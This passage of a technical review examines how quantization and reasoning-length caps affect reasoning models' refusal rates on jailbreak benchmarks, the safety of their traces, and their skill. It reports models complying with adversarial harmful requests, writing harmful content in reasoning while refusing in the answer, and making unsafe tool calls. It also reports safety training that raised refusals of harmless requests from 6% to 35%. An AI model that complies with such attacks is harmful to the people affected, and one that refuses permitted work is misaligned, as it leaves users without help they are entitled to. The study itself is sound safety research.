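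Safety reasoning always made up a larger share of the traces that ended in refusal than of those that did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that models fail against complex attacks because their safety reasoning does not keep up with the complexity of the attacks.

The falling share exaggerates this. If refusals and compliant replies had traces of similar length, multiplying each share by the average trace length gives about 204 tokens of safety reasoning in refusals at level 1 and 272 at level 3. By this estimate, the model wrote at least as much about safety when refusing complex requests as when refusing simple ones, but the rest of the trace grew faster.

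The table also does not show that safety reasoning causes refusals, since a model may write about safety because it is already going to refuse. Greater total length did not protect the model. The longest traces had the highest attack success rate, presumably because their requests were the hardest.

Training gives a more direct test. The RAPO method first teaches a model to begin every trace with a safety analysis. Reinforcement learning then rewards an analysis that suits the complexity of the request, and separately rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts:

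| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| First stage only | 36.1% |
| With the reward for safety analysis only | 34.4% |
| With the reward for the final reply only | 22.3% |
| With both rewards | 15.8% |

Rewarding better safety analysis did little by itself, but it seems to help when combined with the reward for the final reply, where it lowered the attack success rate by a further 6.5 points. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from rewarding the final reply.

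Some of the improvement may also come from general caution. When Ri and colleagues applied RAPO to Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 34.7%, but refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from 6.0% to 35.0%. Wei and colleagues found a smaller effect on XSTest, where the share of harmless requests that the same model answered fell from 99.2% to 90.4%.

RAPO has one clear advantage under a cap. Because the safety analysis comes first, a cap would usually remove other reasoning before it.

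### Reasoning switched off

Zhao and colleagues made five reasoning models answer immediately by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker right after the prompt. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates (%) on StrongREJECT, which they used for plain harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak.

| Model | StrongREJECT, reasoning on | StrongREJECT, off | WildJailbreak, reasoning on | WildJailbreak, off |
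|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3 | 79.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0 | 88.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4 | 64.8 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 89.2 | 99.2 | 28.3 | 89.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.0 | 98.3 | 10.7 | 59.7 |

Refusals rose in every case when the models skipped reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning generally makes models safer. This may be because training on long reasoning traces weakens refusals that the model learned earlier, and skipping the trace partly restores them. The chat model that OpenThinker-7B was trained from refused 95.2% of the StrongREJECT requests, while OpenThinker-7B refused 37.3% with reasoning and 79.8% without it.

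That explanation doesn't fit the distilled Llama model, which refused 89.1% of the WildJailbreak prompts without reasoning, compared with 19.5% for its original chat version. General caution may have contributed. The study's results can't rule this out, because none of its six benchmarks checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Switching reasoning off also made the model much less capable, lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 71.6% to 41.2%.

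A trace's content seems to matter more than its length. In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced each trace with a GPT-4o summary and had the model answer from the summary. On WildJailbreak, all five models' refusal rates stayed within 4 points of their rates with the full trace. If length itself caused the unsafe replies, the summaries should have helped more.

Zhao and colleagues also found that traces tended to be longer on tasks where a reasoning model did worse than its chat version. On StrongREJECT, OpenThinker-7B's traces averaged 2,410 tokens where the model did worse and 1,422 where it did better. This is weak evidence that long reasoning causes harm, because a model that refuses can stop early.

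Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful requests with reasoning on and off, and found that the effect of reasoning depended on model size. Reasoning made the answers of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier. It made mid-sized models safer but the 235-billion-parameter model riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute this reversal to a tendency in very capable models to help with whatever a user asks. Only one model that large supports this explanation, so the cause could be something else about its training.

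The two studies also switched reasoning off differently. Qwen3 has a built-in mode for answering directly. The models Zhao and colleagues tested normally reason first, so forcing them to skip the trace makes them run under unusual conditions. This may explain why the results for these models were more uniform.

### Safe answers and unsafe traces

A model may refuse in its answer after describing something harmful in its reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues gave twelve open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and scored the final answers and traces separately. Refusal rates in the final answers hardly changed with the budget. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of requests at every budget. But the safety of the traces fell by 20 to 40% as the budget grew.

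The fall may be larger than it would be in normal use. Budget forcing makes a model continue when it tries to stop, and the Qwen3-1.7B traces in Wei and colleagues' tests averaged at most 1,096 tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, many models probably wrote far more than they would have without forcing, and some of the harmful text may have appeared only in the extra text.

Longer reasoning did improve the final answers against two other kinds of attack. QwQ-32B ignored unwanted instructions in a document about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. It kept a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the shorter reasoning and 80% with the longer. Harmful requests usually come with no reminder of which rule to follow, but Wu and colleagues explain that the prompts in these two tests included one, and longer reasoning helped the model apply it.

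The reasoning trace can itself do harm if users can read it or if the model can act while writing it. Someone running an open model can normally read the whole trace, so a cap on reasoning length could reduce the harmful text they see even if the refusal rate stays the same. If a hard cut-off stops the model before it answers, the trace is the entire reply. Tools add another risk because a model may call one while reasoning. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, Phi-4-Reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000.

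Safe traces and safe answers do not always go together. Zhao and colleagues labelled both on WildJailbreak:

| Trace and answer | Distilled Llama 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Both unsafe | 63.3% | 83.9% |

Checking only the Llama model's answers would have missed harmful traces in 17% of cases. The model's safe traces also led to unsafe answers 43% of the time.

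Gao and colleagues argue that harmful content is concentrated near the end of a reasoning trace. If so, a cap on reasoning length might remove much of it. They infer the location of the harmful content from correlations between models' overall scores rather than from where harmful passages occur, so their argument is weak support for using a cap as a safeguard.

### Early commitment to refuse or comply

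If refusal or compliance is determined before a model starts to reason, the length of the trace should have little effect on whether it refuses. Ri and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that might provoke a refusal, with more harmless prompts for some analyses. Four classifiers labelled the final answers. The researchers ran the models in BF16, although OpenAI supplies most of gpt-oss-20b's weights in MXFP4.

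The researchers first recorded the activations in the model's last layer at the first token of the trace, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model would refuse. Given one refused request and one answered request, the probe rated the refused one more likely to be refused 84 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe given only the first word performed close to chance. The signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

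This shows that the outcome is predictable, but not necessarily that the model has already decided. Some requests are much more likely to draw a refusal than others, and the probe may only be detecting those requests. The harmful prompts also came from two collections, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting which collection a prompt came from.

In a second experiment, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one off after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. They then drew eight final answers from every cut-off trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measure disagreement as

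4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged less than 0.2 after only 20% of the trace, which is about the value for a 95-to-5 split. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares answers from the same cut-off point. A model that always complied after 20% of its trace and always refused after 100% would also score zero at both points. Comparing each trace's refusal rates at 20% and 100% would better test the effect of a cap.

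Their comparison of reasoning on and off is more direct. They drew 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by whether most were refusals. This majority label stayed the same for between 70 and 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. If reasoning changes 30% of the labels, mostly in one direction, the effect on a safety score is large.

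Reasoning sometimes changes whether a model refuses, but not often. Ri and colleagues also examined sentences where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15 to 34% of traces contained such a switch. To measure the effect of each switch, they drew 100 answers from the trace up to just before the switch and 100 from the trace with the switch included. Between 71 and 92% of switches made no significant difference, often because at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a switch did make a difference, the answers nearly always shifted in the same direction as the trace.

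### Predictions for a cap

If a model decides early in its trace whether to refuse, cutting the trace off midway should have little effect on how often it refuses openly harmful requests. A 512-token cap keeps at least the first fifth of any trace up to 2,560 tokens long, and the answers drawn from a trace mostly agreed by that point. Wu and colleagues found that refusal rates stayed flat even with 100 tokens, which fits this prediction well.

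The prediction does not cover switching reasoning off, which raised the distilled Llama model's refusals on WildJailbreak by 61 points. It also may not hold for a model trained to be brief, because the training changes the weights and may change what the model commits to.

Requests with hidden harm are a likely exception. If the model has to combine information to work out the aim, it may reach the cap before it recognizes the harm. The results for gpt-oss at low effort suggest that this could matter a lot, although an effort setting is not the same as a cap.

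If a model largely decides whether to refuse while reading the prompt, low precision and a cap on reasoning length might barely interact. Rounding could change the decision before the reasoning trace begins, and further reasoning would seldom reverse it, so quantization would reduce refusals by about as much with long reasoning as with short. Their effects are more likely to compound when the model must reason to find the harm, especially if the quantized model needs more tokens to do so.

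## Experiments that vary precision and reasoning length together

Few experiments vary both precision and reasoning length, and most of those measure only skill. In October 2025, Kim and colleagues published the largest, in which they looked for the best use of a fixed amount of memory. A month earlier, Balaji and colleagues had published a smaller experiment that also covers safety and compares models at equal time. Two studies from 2026 tested 2-bit copies of models at several reasoning lengths.

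### Memory for weights and memory for tokens

Kim and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits and quantized to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ. They used budget forcing to hold the reasoning at one of eight lengths, from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, and averaged the scores of 32 replies to each question. The first version of the paper covers AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The ICLR 2026 version adds LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and two more model families.

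The memory needed is the size of the weights plus the size of the KV cache. The table gives both in units of 2^30 bytes, which the paper calls GB.

| Model | Weights, 4 bits | Weights, 8 bits | Weights, 16 bits | Cache for 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.40 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.26 | 1.93 | 3.78 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.49 | 4.19 | 7.49 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.68 | 8.94 | 15.26 | 4.12 |
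| Qwen3-14B | 9.30 | 15.50 | 27.51 | 4.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.01 | 32.66 | 61.02 | 7.32 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, each token adds 147,456 bytes to the cache, so 30,000 tokens add 4.12 GB. With 8-bit weights the total is 4.19 + 4.12 = 8.31 GB. The same 8.31 GB allows a different number of tokens at each precision:

| Precision | Weights | Left for the cache | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
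| 16 bits | 7.49 GB | 0.82 GB | 6,000 |
| 8 bits | 4.19 GB | 4.12 GB | 30,000 |
| 4 bits | 2.49 GB | 5.82 GB | 42,000 |

Going from 16 to 8 bits makes room for 24,000 more tokens, but going from 8 to 4 bits adds only 12,000 more. The last 12,000 also help less if the model has usually finished reasoning by then. Eight bits is therefore a natural compromise for this model on long problems, as long as 8-bit rounding does little damage.

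### The threshold near an 8-bit model of 4 billion parameters

According to Kim and colleagues, the best use of extra memory depends on how much the weights already take up. Below about 4.2 GB, which is the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at eight bits, larger weights raised accuracy more than longer reasoning did. Above that size, longer reasoning was the better choice until accuracy stopped rising. These pairs of configurations use about the same amount of memory:

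| Test and memory | Larger weights, fewer tokens | Score | Smaller weights, more tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 3.0 GB | 1.7B, 8 bits, 10,000 tokens | 83.0% | 0.6B, 8 bits, 22,000 tokens | 70.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, 6.2 GB | 4B, 8 bits, 14,000 tokens | 61.7% | 1.7B, 16 bits, 22,000 tokens | 42.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, 10.5 GB | 14B, 4 bits, 6,000 tokens | 26.8% | 4B, 16 bits, 22,000 tokens | 65.0% |

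The size of the cache probably explains much of the threshold. In the smallest model, the cache for a 30,000-token trace takes up 3.20 GB, more than twice as much as the 16-bit weights, and the same memory could hold a much larger model. In the 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, a cache of the same length is only 12% of the size of the weights. In the 4-billion-parameter model at eight bits, a full-length cache is about as large as the weights.

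The threshold would be different for other models and tasks. On MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, accuracy levelled off once the weights exceeded roughly 3.8 GB, the size of the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

The threshold also assumes that the model handles one request at a time. If 16 requests share the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model and each has a trace of 30,000 tokens, the memory per request is 7.49/16 + 4.12 = 4.59 GB at 16 bits and 2.49/16 + 4.12 = 4.28 GB at four bits. Four-bit weights then save only 7% of the memory, compared with 43% for a single request. A busy server therefore gains much less room for reasoning from low-precision weights than a laptop handling one request.

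A user who runs out of memory can also shrink the cache. Kim and colleagues compared rounding the cache to fewer bits with eviction, which deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant or redundant. In the 4-billion-parameter model, keeping 8,192 entries takes nearly the same memory (about 1.13 GB) as keeping 30,000 entries at four bits (about 1.09 GB). With that much memory, eviction preserved almost all of this model's best AIME accuracy with 16-bit weights, whereas a 4-bit cache substantially lowered the accuracy of models this small. In larger models the two methods were about equally good. Eviction lets a model keep reasoning after a full cache would have run out of memory, so limited memory does not always force a choice between low precision and short reasoning.

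### Four bits on GPQA and on AIME

Four-bit weights were a poor use of memory on AIME. The 8-billion-parameter model at eight bits consistently beat the 14-billion-parameter model at four bits, despite using slightly less memory. The 32-billion-parameter model at four bits takes 18 GB, but it did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model at eight bits and the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which each take less than 16 GB. Higher precision was also the better choice on LiveCodeBench, but 4-bit weights were usually best on GPQA-Diamond. AWQ and an 8-bit floating-point format gave nearly the same AIME curves as GPTQ, so the pattern does not depend on one rounding method.

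Kim and colleagues suggest that knowledge depends mostly on the number of parameters, while mathematics needs accurate weights. If so, a user with a fixed amount of memory would want more parameters at lower precision for GPQA and fewer at higher precision for AIME. The suggestion fits the larger losses that other researchers found on hard mathematics at low precision, but the experiment did not test it directly.

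Other differences between the tests could produce the same result. If going from 8 to 14 billion parameters adds little on AIME, even a small loss from rounding would outweigh the gain. GPQA also seems to depend less on finishing the reasoning, since in the tests by Zavidnyi and colleagues, forcing an answer produced correct answers from far more of the interrupted traces on GPQA than on AIME. Extra tokens would then help less on GPQA, so more of the memory can go to parameters.

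These results are compatible with the small losses at four bits in other tests, because a 4-bit copy can score within two points of the original model and still score lower than a smaller model with 8-bit weights.

### Compounding at equal tokens

Kim and colleagues tested every model at three precisions and eight reasoning lengths, but they plot the scores against memory and do not calculate the interaction between precision and length. The equal-memory pairs can't be used to calculate it either, because most of them differ in number of parameters as well as in precision or length.

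Their main conclusion about small models on AIME concerns the separate losses. They found that the extra tokens made possible by 4-bit weights did not make up for the accuracy lost. In other words, an 8-bit copy with a shorter budget scored higher than a 4-bit copy with a longer one. Subtracting both scores from that of the 8-bit copy with the longer budget gives

loss from going to 4 bits at long length > loss from the shorter budget at 8 bits

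This comparison shows whether 4-bit precision or a shorter reasoning budget lowers the score more. It leaves out the 4-bit copy's score with the shorter budget, which would show whether the two losses compound.

AIME is also difficult to use for this purpose. Two thousand tokens are too few for most of its problems, so small models will score close to zero at any precision. The middle token budgets are more informative.

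Budget forcing also complicates the comparison at long lengths, because making a model reason for longer than necessary could lower its accuracy on MATH-500. If low precision makes a model more likely to abandon a correct answer, forced continuation will widen the precision gap at long lengths and push the interaction towards sub-additivity. The interaction may be different when the model is allowed to stop on its own.

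### Safety training with a length target

Balaji and colleagues began with two L1 models, of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave fewer safe replies than other models of its size, and they attribute this to its training on only mathematics and science. They therefore trained both models for another 300 iterations on SafeChain, a set of safety prompts with reasoning traces, while still penalizing them for missing the requested length.

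The researchers then used GPTQ to make 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the models. The rounding came after safety training, so the models could not adapt to it. They tested each copy at length targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, using skill tests and the 60 adversarial prompts from StrongREJECT.

A target is only a request, so two copies with the same target may write different amounts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how far this can go when the request is part of an ordinary prompt:

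| Requested tokens | Average used by Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +69% |
| 512 | 667 | +30% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −28% |

The L1 models should follow length targets more closely because they were trained to do so, but rounding might weaken that control. If a 4-bit copy used 300 or 900 tokens and the original used 512, the comparison would not be fair. Balaji and colleagues report results by target length but not the average length each copy used.

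### Less skill gained from longer reasoning

On AIME, GPQA and LSAT (questions from the American law school admission test), scores rose with the target length at every precision, but they rose less in the quantized copies and least at four bits. A copy that gains less from longer reasoning also loses less when reasoning is shortened, so the two effects are sub-additive, meaning that quantization and short reasoning together lower the score by fewer points than the sum of their separate effects.

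A floor effect may be responsible. Balaji and colleagues report that the 4-bit copies scored much lower on all three tests at every length. Extra tokens will not help a copy that has fallen to the level of guessing unless it recovers some ability to reason. Without the numerical scores, it is unclear how close the copies were to guessing.

The 4-bit copies may also have been poorly made. In other tests, using GPTQ to reduce the weights of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4 bits lowered its average score by only about two points. Balaji and colleagues do not report which sample text they used to prepare their copies or how many weights shared a scale, and both choices can have a large effect. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what well-made 4-bit copies do with longer reasoning.

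### The safety gap at 512 tokens

The 4-bit results for safety look worse. At a target of 512 tokens, the share of safe replies fell from 40% to 10%, or from 24 prompts to 6. The standard error of this difference, if the two sets of replies are independent, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 60) = 0.074, or 7.4 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 15 to 45 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Garbled text is also unlikely to explain the result, because Llama Guard would tend to label nonsense as safe. This 4-bit copy evidently gave harmful replies to requests that the original had handled safely.

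Whether the losses compound depends on the gap at longer lengths, but Balaji and colleagues give a number for the 4-bit gap only at 512 tokens and plot the other scores. They report that safety rose with length at every precision, but not whether it rose less in the quantized copies, as skill did.

Suppose that longer reasoning raised the original model's rate of safe replies from 40% to 60%. The losses from low precision and short reasoning would compound only if the 4-bit copy gained more than 20 points, rising from 10% to above 30%. If it reached 45%, the gap between the two models would shrink from 30 points to 15, and the interaction would be +15 points. If it reached only 20%, the gap would grow to 40 points, and the interaction would be −10 points.

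A constant effect on the odds would produce the last of these. Going from 40% to 10% divides the odds of a safe reply by six, and dividing the odds at 60% by six gives 20%. A 30-point gap at short length is therefore compatible with rounding that divides the odds by the same factor at every length.

With 60 prompts and one greedy reply to each, even an apparent interaction of 10 or 15 points in the plotted curves could easily be due to chance.

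At eight bits, safety fell by 3 to 7%, or two to four prompts if these are percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true effect could be zero. A few labels would also be expected to change, as happened with Kaya's 8-bit copies.

### Eight bits at equal time

Balaji and colleagues conclude that a quantized model can match the original in the same time, because its greater speed lets it write more tokens. They tested this only at eight bits, excluding the 4-bit copies because of their low skill scores. The table gives the speeds they measured on an A100 graphics card with one request at a time. The last column is the 8-bit speed divided by the original's.

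| Model and test | 16 bits, tokens per second | 8 bits, tokens per second | Tokens possible in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME | 42.11 | 69.19 | 1.64 times as many |
| 8B, AIME | 23.18 | 37.21 | 1.61 times as many |
| 1.5B, StrongREJECT | 71.60 | 107.33 | 1.50 times as many |
| 8B, StrongREJECT | 31.04 | 45.10 | 1.45 times as many |

Their main comparisons give the 8-bit copy twice as many tokens as the original, which is more than the speed allows. Dividing tokens by speed gives these times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

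| Test | Original, 1,024 tokens | 8-bit copy, 2,048 tokens | Extra time for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 24.3 s | 29.6 s | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 14.3 s | 19.1 s | 33% |

For AIME, the paper gives the copy's time as 22.06 seconds instead of 29.6, which would make it faster than the original. The figure is exactly three times the 7.355 seconds given for 512 tokens, but 2,048 tokens is four times as many, so this is probably a multiplication error. With the corrected time, the copy takes about five seconds longer than the original to reach a similar score.

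The safety comparison has the same problem, even with the times stated in the paper: 19.08 seconds for the copy and 14.91 for the original, which Balaji and colleagues describe as similar. The copy was slower and 1.4% less safe. An equal-time test would have limited it to about 1,535 tokens, and its safety score would probably have been slightly lower still, since safety rose with length.

Some of the scores cannot be exact. With one answer to each of 30 AIME problems, every score must be a multiple of 3.33 points, but the paper reports 12.66% and 10.92%. It also reports a change of 1.4 points on 60 prompts, where the smallest possible change is 1.67. Averages over several runs, a larger set of AIME problems or values read from a chart could explain the numbers, but the paper describes a single greedy sample.

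The claim remains plausible at eight bits, since the measured losses were small and the copies were considerably faster. On StrongREJECT, the eight-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter model took 31% less time than the original to write 2,048 tokens, and its safety score was 2% lower. (The paper reports a time saving of 16.4%, which again does not match the measured speeds.) But showing an advantage at equal time requires comparing the models at matched times, and the four lengths tested do not allow that comparison.

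The speed-up also depends on the software and hardware. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) served Qwen3 models on a newer graphics card, with most of the weights packed into 4-bit containers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model generated 408 tokens per second, slightly fewer than the 424 of the 16-bit version. But packing raised the speed by 45% at 8 billion parameters and by 74% at 14 billion. For a small model on fast software, low precision may therefore give no extra tokens in the same amount of time.

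Kim and colleagues also give reason to doubt that 4-bit weights would do well if models were compared at equal waiting time. In their tests on AIME, 4-bit weights never gave the best accuracy for a given waiting time at any model size, and the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 or 16 bits usually offered the best balance between accuracy and waiting time.

### Two-bit copies with forced answers

Sukthanker and Cameron provide the most direct measurement of how precision and reasoning length interact to affect skill. In an appendix to their paper on a method for storing weights in about two bits each, they compare several such copies of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. They stop the reasoning at a fixed length and force an answer. The last column of the table gives the interaction between 16,000 and 1,000 tokens, calculated from their scores.

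| Copy | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 74.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% | – |
| ThinkBit, scales retrained | 40.4% | 44.4% | 45.2% | −11.0 |
| ThinkBit, quantization-aware training | 42.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% | −18.8 |
| GGUF, Q2_K | 41.4% | 43.2% | 41.4% | −15.8 |
| GGUF, UD-IQ2_M | 28.2% | 27.8% | 24.8% | −19.2 |
| GGUF, UD-IQ2_XXS | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.8% | −16.0 |

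For Q2_K, a ready-made preset, the precision gap is 74.2 − 41.4 = 32.8 points with short reasoning and 90.0 − 41.4 = 48.6 points with long reasoning. The interaction is 32.8 − 48.6 = −15.8 points. With 500 questions and independent errors, its standard error is about 3.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Short reasoning lowered the original's score but left the Q2_K copy's unchanged, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, whether measured in points, ratios or log-odds. A floor at zero cannot explain the Q2_K result, because a score of 41% leaves plenty of room to fall. It does explain the result for the UD-IQ2_XXS copy, whose score was already close to zero.

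Low precision and a limit on reasoning length probably cause failures on many of the same questions. If a problem takes thousands of tokens to solve, the original model cannot solve it when it must answer after 1,000 tokens, and the 2-bit copy may be unable to solve it at any length. Adding the losses measured separately would then count that problem twice.

Capping the reasoning length improved the Q2_K copy's score. It scored 41.4% when Sukthanker and Cameron forced an answer after 1,000 tokens, but 27.8% when they let it run for up to 32,000 tokens without forcing one. Many of its long traces never reached an answer, so stopping them early lost nothing, as with a model caught in a loop.

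These copies are much more damaged than a typical 4-bit copy. Q2_K is 0.78 GB, or about 3.6 bits per parameter counting the parts kept at higher precision, but it scored less than half as high as the original at 16,000 tokens. Copies that retain most of their skill may keep improving with longer reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron trained ThinkBit's best version on reasoning traces, and it scored 73.0% on MATH-500, but they did not include it in their test with forced answers.

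A larger model gave a similar result on a different test. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B with a 2-bit GPTQ copy on GPQA-Diamond, using limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The original model's accuracy rose with the limit, reaching 66.2% at 32,000 tokens, while the copy's accuracy stayed nearly flat and reached 42.9%. The precision gap was therefore larger with long reasoning, so the combined effect of low precision and short reasoning was again sub-additive. Guessing would give about 25%, so a floor effect is not an obvious cause.

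Alimaskina and colleagues also measured how much of each trace came after the model had first written an answer. If L is the length of the trace and A is the position of the first answer, this share is

(L − A) / L

As the limit increased, the share fell in the original model and rose sharply in the 2-bit copy. The original used the extra tokens to work towards an answer, while the copy used many of them to continue after it had already reached one. This fits the argument that a limit does less harm when the reasoning it cuts off is mostly repetition.

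The results at two bits do not show what happens at three or four. At three bits, Lian and colleagues' results from testing agents give only an ambiguous hint of compounding.

### When two bits are slower than sixteen

Two-bit weights made each token faster but could make the whole reply slower. Alimaskina and colleagues measured 1.62 times the original's speed for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 3.04 times for the 32-billion-parameter one, with one request at a time. They then grouped their pairs of models and tests by how badly 2-bit precision had affected them:

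| Effect of 2-bit precision | Average trace, 16 bits | Average trace, 2 bits | Overall speed relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy nearly unchanged | 861 | 1,027 | 2.59 |
| Accuracy lower, traces well formed | 396 | 738 | 1.63 |
| Traces often unfinished | 1,792 | 12,222 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy collapsed | 9,111 | 24,978 | 0.44 |

Where many traces were unfinished, the 2-bit copies took more than four times as long as the originals. Whether many traces went unfinished depended on both the model and the task. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 43.4 and finished its reasoning on 27% of questions.

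Alimaskina and colleagues warn that tests with short token limits overestimate the time saved by low precision, because they stop the low-precision model before it can waste tokens. This warning applies to anyone who plans to run the model without a cap. For someone who will cap it at 4,000 tokens, the relevant result is the one at 4,000 tokens, where the cap limits the waste and the faster speed per token is more likely to save time overall.

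They also tested a selective alternative to a fixed cap. Their software checked for any run of 20 tokens that appeared at least four times within the latest 1,024. When it found one, it returned the answer the copy had written before the loop, or started again with the full-precision model if there was no answer. This raised the 8-billion-parameter copy's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Much of that gain may come from the full-precision model, so it does not measure how much skill a cap would restore to the copy alone. The method also requires keeping the full-precision model available, so it does not help a user who chose two bits to fit a small machine.

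### Later studies of safety

No later study appears to have varied precision and reasoning length together and measured safety. *Scalability of reasoning models under compute constraints*, listed at NeurIPS 2025, is almost certainly Balaji and colleagues' experiment under another title, because the two abstracts are nearly identical.

Several studies combine two of three elements: varying precision, varying reasoning length and measuring safety. Prasad and Pal varied precision and measured safety, but they varied temperature rather than reasoning length. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort and measured safety, but their models' weights were already at about four bits, and they had no 16-bit comparison. Lotfi and colleagues shortened reasoning at several precisions, but they did so by penalizing hesitation words rather than capping length, and they measured only skill.

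*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) combines budget forcing with a 4-bit, 7-billion-parameter model for small devices. The developers trained the reasoning components directly on the quantized model so that the components could adapt to its rounding errors, and concluded that the model could reason roughly as well as much larger ones. Balaji and colleagues instead did their safety training at full precision, before quantization. Safety training on the quantized model might prevent some of the loss they found at four bits, but neither study tested this.

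Balaji and colleagues' data could show more about the combined effect of precision and reasoning length than their paper reports. They tested the same 60 prompts at three precisions and four lengths, which gives twelve scores for each model size. With the safety label for every prompt, anyone could calculate the interaction at each length and its paired standard error without running the models again.
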